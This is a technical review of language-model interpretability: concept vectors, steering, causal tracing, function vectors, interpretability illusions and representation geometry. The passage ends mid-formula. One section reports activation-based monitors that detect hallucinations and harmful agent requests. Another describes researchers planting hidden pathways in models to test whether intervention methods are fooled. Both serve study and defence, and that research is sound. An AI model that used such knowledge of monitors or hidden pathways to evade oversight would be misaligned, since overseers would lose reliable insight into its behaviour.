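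A university group could therefore easily build a catalogue of thousands of named concepts. Other parts of the work need more data or hardware. In the preprint, one hallucination monitor learned from 7,000 examples, and experiments on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model required two or three much larger machines.

The method worked in Chinese and Hindi as well as English, according to Patringenaru. This result would be most useful for an atlas if a vector learned from English text had the same effect on Hindi text, because vectors learned separately in each language could be unrelated. In the preprint, the researchers treated the language itself as the concept. They trained on half-finished translations and found vectors that made a model answer an English question in Spanish or Mandarin. Difference of means, linear regression and the other simple methods did this about as well as RFM.

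### Monitors against judge models

Beaglehole and colleagues also tested their detectors as monitors for hallucination, meaning false or invented content. They compared monitors that read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B with GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024, which judged the text from a prompt. This table gives the accuracy of the best version of each method, in percent:

| Task | With RFM | Logistic regression | GPT-4o |
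|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 93.8 | 93.5 | 65.2 |
| HaluEval, general | 84.6 | 81.8 | 65.2 |
| FAVA | 68.4 | 61.4 | 66.9 |
| HaluEval-Wild | 70.2 | 67.9 | 46.2 |

In the first row, the gap between the monitors and GPT-4o is large, but RFM and ordinary logistic regression score almost the same. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from reading the activations with labelled examples. RFM helped more in the second row, where the team applied directions learned from question answering to other kinds of response. With a single layer, RFM scored 82.0 percent and logistic regression scored 71.0 percent. Combining layers closed most of that gap.

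The other comparisons with GPT-4o are weaker. On FAVA, the difference is smaller than the margins of error, and GPT-4o had a slightly higher F1 score (0.660 against 0.652), a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. The HaluEval-Wild task is to sort queries into six types likely to provoke hallucinations, so it doesn't test whether a method can spot a false answer. GPT-4o also has the same scores and margins of error on both HaluEval tasks, which could be a copying mistake.

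The team reported F1 scores on three further benchmarks. On harmful requests to AI agents, the best monitor scored 0.850 and GPT-4o scored 0.127. On toxic chat, the best monitor scored 0.754 and GPT-4o 0.544, but a small model trained for that benchmark scored 0.772. On truthfulness, the best monitor on the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.890, a monitor on the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.909, and GPT-4o scored 0.899. GPT-4o may have had an advantage on truthfulness because earlier GPT models had written many of the texts.

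These tests show that a small model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't use well when asked directly. When Llama-3.1-8B itself judged the HaluEval answers, it was right 60 percent of the time. The tests don't show that a monitor would beat a current judge, because GPT-4o is far behind the best models of late 2026. In most of the tests, the monitors also had the advantage of training on labelled examples from the same benchmark.

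### Choosing which positions to learn from

Davarmanesh and colleagues found that the method's success depended heavily on which token the activations came from, a choice the earlier work had treated as a detail. Every prompt to Llama-3.1-8B ended with the same four tokens: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. The earlier study had used activations from the closing marker. With those activations, RFM vectors steered the model successfully for 10.3 percent of fears and 99.0 percent of moods. With activations from the opening marker, the figures were 74.5 and 72.5 percent. A researcher who tried only the closing marker might have concluded that the model had no usable direction for most fears.

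At each layer, the follow-up selected whichever of the four tokens attended most strongly to the instruction that introduces the concept, such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage". It also changed the labels. An instruction to act afraid of snakes should strongly affect the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" and hardly affect the answer to "What color is the sky?", yet ordinary training labels both prompts 1. Davarmanesh and colleagues replaced the 1 with the amount of attention from the selected token to the instruction. Prompts without the instruction kept the label 0.

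The table shows average steering success over the 512 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, in percent:

| Method | Closing marker | Position chosen by attention | Attention-based labels as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 49.3 | 78.2 | 94.8 |
| Linear regression | 40.2 | 50.8 | 83.5 |
| Difference of means | 42.1 | 74.4 | cannot use them |

Position mattered more than the choice of algorithm. A plain difference of means from the right position came within four points of RFM from the same position, and did far better than RFM did from the wrong position.

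GPT-4o judged the steered answers to five questions per concept, and the percentages are somewhat generous because they count only the best steering strength for each question. In one case, attention-based labels did worse than ordinary ones, scoring 72.5 percent against 83.0 on Llama-3.1-70B with the usual amount of data. Tripling the data brought the two roughly level. On the newer Llama-3.3-70B, attention-based labels were better with either amount.

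The positive prompts for a concept also share one instruction that the negative prompts lack. The vector for the fear of marriage could therefore partly represent being told to play a part, or the particular wording of that instruction. The vector's success at steering shows that it carries something specific to the fear, but Noël's results suggest that a different instruction could yield a noticeably different direction. Using several instructions per concept would be an easy precaution.

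Davarmanesh and colleagues also used attention to estimate where concepts are located. For each layer, they counted how often the chosen token's attention to the instruction was higher than chance would explain. In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were generally highest between layers 5 and 20. In the larger models, only a small share of layers scored highly, towards the front in Llama and towards the back in Qwen. On 25 sampled concepts, steering the high-scoring layers worked much better than steering the low-scoring ones. One limitation for an atlas is that the scores identify layers where a model takes in an instruction, such as one to be afraid of marriage. A model reading a novel about a broken engagement gets no such instruction and might represent the fear in other layers.

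## Changing a concept and measuring the effect

Researchers can test whether a model uses a concept's representation by changing it, but the answer depends on how they change it, how strongly, and what they compare the result with.

### Operations on an activation

Let h be the activation at one layer and position, and let v be a vector of length one that stands for the concept. It could be a difference of means, an SAE feature or the output vector of a single neuron. The common operations, where v·h is the activation's extent along v, are:

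| Operation | New activation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a scaled vector | h + αv | v·h rises by α |
| Clamping to a value c | h + (c − v·h)v | v·h becomes c |
| Projecting out | h − (v·h)v | v·h becomes 0 |
| Swapping concepts u and v | h + (b − a)(u − v) | their coordinates, a and b, change places |
| Patching one direction from run A into run B | h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v | run B gets run A's value along v |
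| Patching the whole activation | h_A | run B gets everything from run A |

Suppose h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), so that v·h = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Adding v with a strength of 3 gives

(2, 1) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 3.4)

and the dot product with v rises to 5. Projecting v out gives

(2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

and the dot product with v falls to zero.

Both operations also change the value of any other concept whose direction is not perpendicular to v. If a second concept had the direction (1, 0), the addition would raise its value from 2 to 3.8, and the projection would lower it to 0.8. A change in the output could then come from either concept.

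Clamping differs from adding when activations vary. For the activation (−1, 2), v·h is 1, so adding 3 raises it to 4, while clamping sets it to 5, as it would for any other activation. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) clamp SAE features without changing the rest of the activation, including the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. If a feature has current value z and dictionary vector d, their procedure for clamping it to c reduces to h + (c − z)d.

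For a swap, a and b are the amounts of u and v in the activation. If the two vectors are at right angles, a = u·h and b = v·h. If they overlap, with u·v = k, each dot product includes some of the other concept, and the correct amounts are

a = (u·h − k(v·h)) / (1 − k²)

b = (v·h − k(u·h)) / (1 − k²)

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the formula for patching along one direction. If v is the concept's direction, the patch moves that concept between runs and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged.

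Researchers also have to choose where to intervene and how strongly. Beaglehole and colleagues add a vector at every layer and token position, with a strength that varies by concept and model. Others change one layer, and only at the last token. If an atlas entry omits these settings, other researchers can't reproduce the effect it reports.

### Tracing a fact

*Causal mediation* measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a particular internal state. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used it to look for the place where a model recalls facts. They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, three times on each statement:

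1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the initial vectors for "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one clean activation, at one layer and one position.

If P is the probability of the correct answer, then

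total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Across 1,000 facts, the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Activations just before the output also had large effects, as expected, but such a strong effect so early in the sentence was unexpected.

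The MLPs appeared to be responsible for the early effect. Restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues then froze the MLPs at that token in their corrupted state and repeated the experiment. Restoring an activation in the lowest layers now had almost no effect, so those activations had been affecting the output through the MLPs above them. Freezing attention instead did not have this result. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers take in a subject and produce its properties, which attention later copies to the end of the sentence.

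To test this, they edited the model's weights with a method called ROME. It treats one MLP matrix as a look-up table in which a vector for the subject retrieves a vector of facts, and changes the matrix just enough to retrieve a new fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. On one benchmark, 99.8 percent of the edits worked. But ordinary fine-tuning of one layer worked 99.6 percent of the time, so a successful edit is weak evidence of where the model had stored the original fact. A harder test with false statements gave better evidence. ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases and left other subjects unchanged, while other methods did poorly at one or the other.

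Tracing a fact to a location in a model may not show where best to edit it, though readers of an atlas would probably assume that it does. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, produced correctly. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of its edit was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent. Edits at layer 6 achieved on average 99 percent of the possible rise in the new answer's probability, and edits at every other tested layer except the last averaged more than 96 percent.

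Hase and colleagues looked for a link between tracing results and editing success by making the editing task resemble tracing, with noise added to the subject and the true answer as the target. Tracing results then predicted editing success to some extent, but the choice of layer to edit was still a much better predictor. Tracing may well identify which activations carry a fact in a given pair of runs, but an edit can write a new answer into the residual stream somewhere else. An atlas entry therefore needs separate fields for where a model computes something and where a change to it works best.

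### Carrying a task from one prompt to another

Models can also represent tasks. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model will usually answer "dirty" without being told to produce opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the attention heads that carry the task from the examples to the final token.

They averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for the same task. Next they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might lead to "small", which left the model without a clear task. They replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. In GPT-J, they selected the ten heads with the largest effects across tasks. The *function vector* for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

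v_task = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + ā₁₀

Adding this vector to a single layer made the model perform the task without any examples. The table gives average accuracy over six tasks, in percent, for queries that the model could answer correctly with ten examples:

| Model | Prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | No examples | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-J | Shuffled examples | 39.1 | 90.8 |
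| Llama 2 (70B) | No examples | 8.2 | 83.8 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Shuffled examples | 52.3 | 96.5 |

Selecting the heads was essential. When Todd and colleagues added the average of GPT-J's whole activation instead, accuracy without examples was only 9.5 percent. The vector also had to be added early enough, because its effect dropped sharply in late layers. This drop suggests that the vector triggers further computation and does not simply favour certain output words.

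The vector for opposites worked even when the prompt called for a synonym. After "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J rarely produced an opposite without the vector, but did so 52.7 percent of the time with it. Results varied between prompts. Over 20 templates with different prefixes and separators, average accuracy without examples was 40.0 percent, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points.

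Larger changes of format affect function vectors more. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that function vectors for the same task were nearly at right angles when one came from open questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. They then looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a concept, whatever the format or language. In each of four Llama and Qwen models, the top five heads by this measure included none of the top five by causal effect, and the two top-twenty lists shared at most four heads.

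In one test, Llama 3.1 70B had to continue a prompt that mixed opposites with translation into French and ended with "salty". Without steering, it gave "sweet" a probability of 2 percent. A function vector from English examples raised this by 56 percentage points. One from French examples favoured pieces of French words, and one from multiple-choice examples mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket. Vectors from the format-independent heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 points when taken from English examples, 54 from French and 35 from multiple-choice. Across all the tests, the vectors from these heads gave more consistent results than the function vectors but smaller gains.

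The heads that best passed one test mostly did poorly on the other, which is a problem for an atlas that requires a representation both to persist across wordings and to causally affect the output. An entry could list both sets of heads, but it would then describe two representations that may not belong to the same mechanism.

### Measuring a steering effect

One striking steered output is weak evidence, because a strong enough push in almost any direction will change what a model writes. Researchers therefore vary the strength of the push and plot a dose-response curve. They also check whether the text stays fluent and relevant, and whether unrelated behaviour changes. For example, Hase and colleagues edited a fact about Paris, then asked the model about Marseille to measure side effects.

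Comparing against a random vector of the same length shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all. Choosing a strength requires held-out prompts, just as choosing a layer does.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) applied much of this to 500 concepts. They took the concepts from descriptions of SAE features and tested two layers in each of Google's open models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that contained it, and 72 ordinary responses served as negative examples. The detection test added harder negatives, which used a related word in a different sense.

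For steering, the model answered ten instructions per concept at 14 strengths. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with 2, 1 and 2 points scores 1.5. If any of the three is zero, the overall score is zero, so a model that only repeats the concept's name scores zero. Wu and colleagues chose the strength on half of the instructions and reported results on the other half.

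| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, which trains small changes to activations | 0.741 | not tested |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | not tested |
| LoRA, which trains small changes to weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, one vector trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
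| SAE feature, chosen by its existing label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

In prompting, another model writes an instruction to include the concept, which is placed before the request. Prompting had a much larger lead on the 9B model, where it scored about 1.07, than on the 2B model, where it scored about 0.7 and ReFT-r1 came close at one layer. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated the prompting test on Gemma-2-9B and reported a score of 1.079, close to the original 1.075.

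The main comparison didn't include random vectors, so it can't show whether the weakest methods did better than random vectors would have. The detection scores also need careful interpretation, because a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.914, so much of the test could be solved without reading activations.

As steering strength increased, relevance to the instruction fell for every method. In the earlier layers, the concept score rose and then fell. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports a similar pattern for personality traits, where too much strength reduces both the trait and the coherence of the text. The ranking of methods is fairly stable. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) added a minimum quality requirement to a 50-concept version of AxBench. A threshold of 1.0 on the benchmark's 0-to-2 scale changed little. Above 1.2, the requirement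 hurt the strongest steering methods the most, and at 1.7 there was no concept on which every method met it.

Absolute scores depend heavily on the protocol. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tested LoRA on the same 500 concepts and the same 2B model with shorter outputs and different instructions. LoRA scored 0.914, compared with about 0.64 in the original study. Scores from different studies therefore shouldn't go into the same table.

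Jørgensen and Hansen challenged the low SAE scores. They suspected that the labels, which other language models had written, were at fault, so they relabelled features of Gemma-2-9B using the tags people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature got the label "baseball" if it was active in posts tagged "baseball" and mostly inactive in others. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several of the sites, the relabelled features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, though still worse than prompting. Features with their original labels scored about as poorly as before.

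The reply is convincing about labels but does not show that a typical SAE feature steers well, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches per site. They also found that the judge gave several texts zero points for the concept, even though those texts were plainly about the labelled topic.

### Good detectors that steer badly

The linear probe detected concepts almost as well as the best method in AxBench but barely steered the model. SAE features show this gap between detection and steering more clearly. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick a feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

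Part of the explanation is geometric. As in the earlier example with four texts, a detector's direction can leave out most of what changes when the concept appears. It may also include components that only cancel distracting variation, and adding those to an activation has no effect on the concept. For this reason, Jørgensen and Hansen steer with the vectors that an SAE uses to rebuild activations rather than those it uses to detect features.

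Wu and colleagues suggest training one vector for both reading and changing a concept, as ReFT-r1 does. Training only for steering is not enough, since a vector trained only to make texts with the concept more likely scored 0.026, the lowest of all. The difference-of-means method may work better than its score suggests, because it averages over all tokens, and the choice of token mattered greatly in Davarmanesh and colleagues' tests. If an atlas entry stores separate vectors for reading and changing a concept, researchers should test each on the task it is meant for.

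### Activations the model would never produce

A steered or patched activation may be one that no text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple proof. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin, so they include (r, 0) and (0, r). Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from the origin.

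Grant and colleagues also measured the effect in real models. Patching with a difference of means, rebuilding activations with an SAE, and patching along learned directions all moved activations away from their natural distribution. This shift can be harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute. It can also switch on a part of the network that is never active on ordinary text, and the output may still look exactly as the researcher predicted.

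Makelov, Lange and Nanda had already described how this happens. Suppose that later layers read only the second coordinate of an activation, and that two prompts, A and B, differ only in the first:

h_A = (2, 0) and h_B = (0, 0)

Copying the whole activation from A to B doesn't change the output. But if a researcher patches along the diagonal, v = (0.71, 0.71), the formula gives (1, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, although it is 0 for both prompts, and the output changes. The activation along the diagonal differs between the prompts because of the first coordinate and affects the output because of the second, so to the researcher the diagonal looks like the direction that carries the concept.

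Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in an MLP layer that earlier work had judged nearly irrelevant to the task. They also showed that such a patch is roughly equivalent to a ROME edit, which would explain why edits succeed in layers where the fact is not stored. They think illusions are less likely in the residual stream, where they found a direction for the same task that passed further checks.

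*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that the definition is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions. It also attributes the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made the dispute testable by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed later activations into an unusual state. They could then switch the pathways off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

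On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the distance between a patched activation and its nearest natural neighbour was worse than guessing at flagging interventions that worked through a planted pathway, with AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46. If anything, these interventions looked more natural than the others.

Liu and Chen got better results by looking at later layers. They limited every later neuron to the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test identified the false successes with AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When only the combination of neurons was unusual, the AUROCs fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A refined version helped in some cases but was no better than guessing on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

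In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent of successes on a grammar task relied on such neurons, but only when the researchers prevented the search from using the genuine directions. Hidden pathways therefore seem rare in ordinary use, though this check would miss any that keep every neuron within its normal range.

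### When a part has more effect than the whole

The risk is greatest when an algorithm chooses the direction. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) adjusts a direction until patching along it makes the model answer as if it had read the other prompt. Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task in models whose planted pathways drove neurons out of range. Between 81 and 100 percent of its successes came mainly through those pathways.

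In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) noticed that in published DAS results on one benchmark, patching along the learned direction typically scored two to three times as high as patching the entire activation, even though the direction is only part of the activation. Researchers had tended to interpret such scores as a sign that DAS isolates concepts especially well.

Let Δ be the difference between the two runs' activations, and let w be the gradient of the output, meaning the direction in which a small change to the activation raises the output fastest. For small changes,

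effect of patching everything = w·Δ

effect of patching along d = (w·d)(d·Δ)

Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Patching everything has an effect of 1, and so does patching along (1, 0), the direction in which the prompts differ. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and patching at right angles to that direction has an effect of −0.207. These two effects add up to 1, the effect of patching everything. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that this always holds for small changes. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching everything only if the rest of the patch would have pushed the output back, which has nothing to do with how cleanly the direction captures the concept.

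DAS finds such directions because its usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. In a test on whether film reviews were positive or negative, using DAS to change Qwen2.5-0.5B's last activation before the output had three times the effect of replacing the whole review. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the real effect, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models.

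An atlas entry should therefore give the effect of patching the whole activation next to the effect of patching its concept vector. In Makelov's example, patching the whole activation has no effect, which exposes the illusion. The comparison is exact when the patch covers every position in a layer and the two prompts line up token by token. When the patch covers fewer positions, the model processes a mixture of the two prompts, and even a whole-activation patch can overshoot the full effect. In Pythia-410m, patching only the adjective and the verb of a review produced about 120 percent of the full effect.

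## What shape concepts take in activation space

Adding a concept vector, projecting it out and patching along it all rely on the concept having a direction. If every concept has one, an atlas can specify each concept in a given layer with a single vector, and readers can predict combinations by adding vectors. If only some concepts do, the atlas has to describe the rest with other shapes.

### The hypothesis in two forms

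In July 2024, Chris Olah of Anthropic divided the linear representation hypothesis into two claims, which Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, quotes in full. The first, "composition as addition", is that an activation is a sum of concept vectors:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Olah's example is feedback in an informal style, which a model would represent by adding the vector for feedback to the vector for informal writing. Under the second claim, "intensity as scaling", each amount a grows with the strength of the concept, or perhaps with the model's confidence that the concept is present. If a text is probably, but not clearly, about Monday, the activation should contain less of the Monday vector. Olah allows that some features may only be on or off.

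Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch gave a formal definition, which Xiong (2026) restates in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*. Let h be the vector from which a model predicts the next token. A vector v linearly represents a yes-or-no concept m if, for every h and every strength α above zero,

P(m | h + αv) > P(m | h)

P(z | h + αv) = P(z | h)

Here z is any concept that can vary independently of m, which Park and colleagues call *causally separable*. For example, a text can be in French or English whether its subject is a man or a woman. Adding v must therefore make m more likely at every strength without changing any causally separable concept.

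A model's predictions do not determine the angles between its concept vectors. Multiplying every h by an invertible matrix, and every unembedding vector by a matrix that compensates, can change the angles without changing the predictions. Park and colleagues therefore use a *causal inner product*, which measures angles so that causally separable concepts are at right angles. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out that this is not always possible, because three independent concepts, for example, cannot all be at right angles in two dimensions. Changing one will then affect another. If models store more concepts than they have dimensions, as superposition implies, the right angles can be only approximate.

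Hewitt credits Smith (2024) with separating a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are linear, from a weak version, that only some have to be. One counterexample is enough to refute the strong version. The weak version is much harder to refute, but someone looking up a single concept can't use it to tell whether that concept is linear.

### Evidence that many concepts are directions

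Good evidence supports the weak version. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes empirical work as overwhelmingly in favour of linear directions. Linear probes and differences of means were among the best detectors of the 500 concepts in AxBench, and function vectors can make a model perform a whole task. The Recursive Feature Machine of Beaglehole and colleagues can fit curved boundaries between classes but still yields single vectors that steer well.

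Most of these results concern one concept at a time, so they provide little evidence about adding concept vectors. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports one favourable result. It steered models to weighted averages of the vectors for several training tasks, and the models' predictions followed the corresponding mixture of tasks, even when several tasks had similar weights. A model that picked only the most likely task could not have done this. *Steer2Adapt* (2026) also steers with weighted sums of concept vectors, but it uses a few examples to search for the best weights. Its success shows that a useful sum exists, but doesn't show that the obvious sum would work without a search.

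Adding the vectors for two concepts may not produce the intended amount of each, and one reason is that the vectors can overlap. *ORBIT* (2026) measured the angles between vectors for different tones of writing at one layer. The cosine similarity was −0.45 for "concise" and "expert", and 0.46 for "casual" and "empathetic". If each vector has length one, adding "concise" and "expert" together moves the activation only 0.55 units along each of them, rather than the intended one unit. Adding "casual" and "empathetic" moves it 1.46 units along each.

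Later layers can make such interference worse. *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026) notes that steering several features at once often makes a model's text incoherent, and attributes this to non-linear functions that set negative values to zero. Suppose overlap adds noise of +1 to one neuron and −1 to another. In a linear system, the two would cancel. If the function sets the −1 to 0, the average error is 0.5, and further layers can amplify it.

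Some concepts may also have no consistent direction. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering vectors worked better when the difference between the two activations in a training pair pointed in a similar direction across pairs. Researchers already compute these differences to build the vector, so an atlas could easily report their average cosine similarity for each concept.

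### Circles and nested regions

Days of the week don't fit well on a straight line, because a line would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that language models arrange days and months in circles. On an ideal circle of radius one, with Monday as day 0, day k has the coordinates

(cos(360° × k/7), sin(360° × k/7))

A linear probe can still recognise each day. The dot product with Monday's vector is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and below zero for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday. Hewitt therefore regards circles as a fairly mild exception, a richer structure that a linear method can still read.

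Adding the vectors causes a bigger problem. On the ideal circle, the vectors for Monday and Wednesday add up to about 1.25 times the vector for Tuesday, so if a model represented "Monday and Wednesday" as their sum, the result would look like an unusually strong Tuesday. An atlas entry for the days of the week should therefore give the plane that contains the circle and each day's position on it, instead of seven unrelated vectors.

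Representing categories requires a structure that can place one concept inside another, such as "eagle" inside "bird". A symmetric measure like similarity cannot do this. In later work, Park and colleagues (2025) represented categories as polytopes (many-sided regions) and related hierarchy to right angles. Xiong objects that this approach defines a category by its members and leaves out the attributes they share.

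Xiong's alternative gives each attribute a direction d and a threshold τ. An object with vector x has the attribute if x·d ≥ τ, which holds on one side of a flat boundary. A concept is the region where all of its attributes hold. As a simplified example, let the first coordinate stand for having feathers and the second for hunting, both with a threshold of 1:

| Animal | Vector | Has feathers | Hunts |
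|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | (2, 0) | yes | no |
| Eagle | (2, 2) | yes | yes |
| Wolf | (0, 2) | no | yes |

If feathers are enough to make something a bird, the region for "bird" includes the robin and the eagle. The region for "bird of prey" also requires a second attribute, which the eagle has and the robin lacks, so it lies inside the region for "bird" and includes only the eagle. Adding attributes makes a region smaller, and the overlap of two regions is the concept with the attributes of both. Real activations rarely separate this cleanly, so Xiong replaces the yes-or-no test with a degree of membership.

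Xiong proves that these regions form a *lattice*, an ordering in which any two concepts have a most general concept below them both and a most specific one above them both. The same mathematics turns any table of objects and attributes into a lattice, even a random table, so the proof doesn't show that a model's lattice matches a real hierarchy. Xiong tested for a match with five sets of terms from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and reports that the embeddings encode such lattices. But GPT-4o chose the attributes and filled in the tables, so part of the standard for comparison came from another language model. A match also wouldn't show whether the model uses the hierarchy when it writes.

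### Curved quantities and a straight-line calculation

Numbers, dates, ages and temperatures lie along curves in activation space, according to studies cited in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026). Numbers, for instance, can form a helix, a curve that rises as it turns. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found that a model uses a curved representation when it counts characters to decide where to break a line. Hindupur and colleagues asked whether a model also needs the curve when it compares two numbers.

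Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers, received one solved example and then an unfinished sentence such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". The main experiment used 1,000 random pairs of two-digit numbers, each in both orders. The numbers in each pair had different first digits so that the model's first output token would identify its answer.

They then patched activations from the pair (60, 10) into a run on (3, 10), and the model answered 3 rather than 60. The patch gave later layers the information that the first number was larger but didn't supply the number itself, so the model evidently works out which position holds the answer and then looks up the number there.

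The activations at layer 13 were curved, but patching along one straight direction at the first number's position was enough to affect the answer. An attention head in layer 14 copied this information to the position of the second number, where the relevant part of the activation became

x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

The functions f₁ and f₂ convert the two numbers, y₁ and y₂, into lengths. The vectors v₁ and v₂ are nearly at right angles and span a plane in a 3,584-dimensional space. Patching this plane had as much effect as patching the whole activation at that position, and patching the two directions separately worked almost as well.

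This strongly supports the idea that concepts compose by addition. It gives weaker support to the idea that intensity corresponds to scaling, because f₁ and f₂ may be non-linear, so the representation of a number twice as large need not be twice as long.

The model compares the lengths in stages. Six MLP neurons in layer 14 respond to limited ranges of numbers or make comparisons within them. Six neurons in layer 15 then combine these partial results into a judgement that covers the full range, and the model stores this judgement along a single direction. When Hindupur and colleagues froze all twelve neurons, patching the plane had much less effect.

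With three numbers, the model again adds a vector for each one. At the second and third numbers, it also stores a yes-or-no flag for whether the current number is the largest so far. A later attention head combines the flags to find the answer.

Hindupur and colleagues limit their conclusion to ordered quantities in one task and one model. They found some of the directions with distributed alignment search, which can exploit shortcuts, though the neurons and attention head they name provide separate evidence. They also show only that changing these directions can change the answer, so the model might be able to solve the task another way without them. An atlas should still record the curve, because other tasks may depend on it, but the entry for comparing numbers needs only the straight directions.

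### One direction for four tasks

The comparison task shows that a model can encode a quantity along a straight line and read it in a highly non-linear way. Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, used steering to show how non-linear this reading can be.

In the first experiment, Hewitt trained a single vector v and four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁v to the activations steered the model for one task alone, and each of the other strengths did the same for a different task. If scaling the vector only changed the intensity of a behaviour, a larger strength would have produced more of the same behaviour.

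In the second experiment, Hewitt trained two steering vectors, each of which worked well for its own task. Their sum steered for a third, unrelated task. If adding vectors combined their behaviours, the sum should have produced both of the original behaviours.

Hewitt ran the experiments on common language models with ordinary steering goals. One of the four tasks was to make responses negative in sentiment, as measured by another language model. A typical prompt was a request for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop. Hewitt chose negative sentiment because responses to such prompts already tend to be slightly positive.

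Training used gradient descent on a *KL-regularised likelihood*. The likelihood term favours vectors that make the desired responses more probable. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and penalising it normally keeps the steered model's predictions close to the original model's.

A few ordinary neurons could produce both results. In an invented example, let x and y be the amounts of v₁ and v₂ that a researcher adds, and let three later neurons each drive a different behaviour:

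n₁ = max(0, x − y)

n₂ = max(0, y − x)

n₃ = max(0, x + y − 1)

Adding one unit of v₁ activates only n₁, and adding one unit of v₂ activates only n₂. Adding one unit of both activates only n₃. For a single vector that has different effects at different strengths, consider

max(0, x − 1) − 2 max(0, x − 2) + max(0, x − 3)

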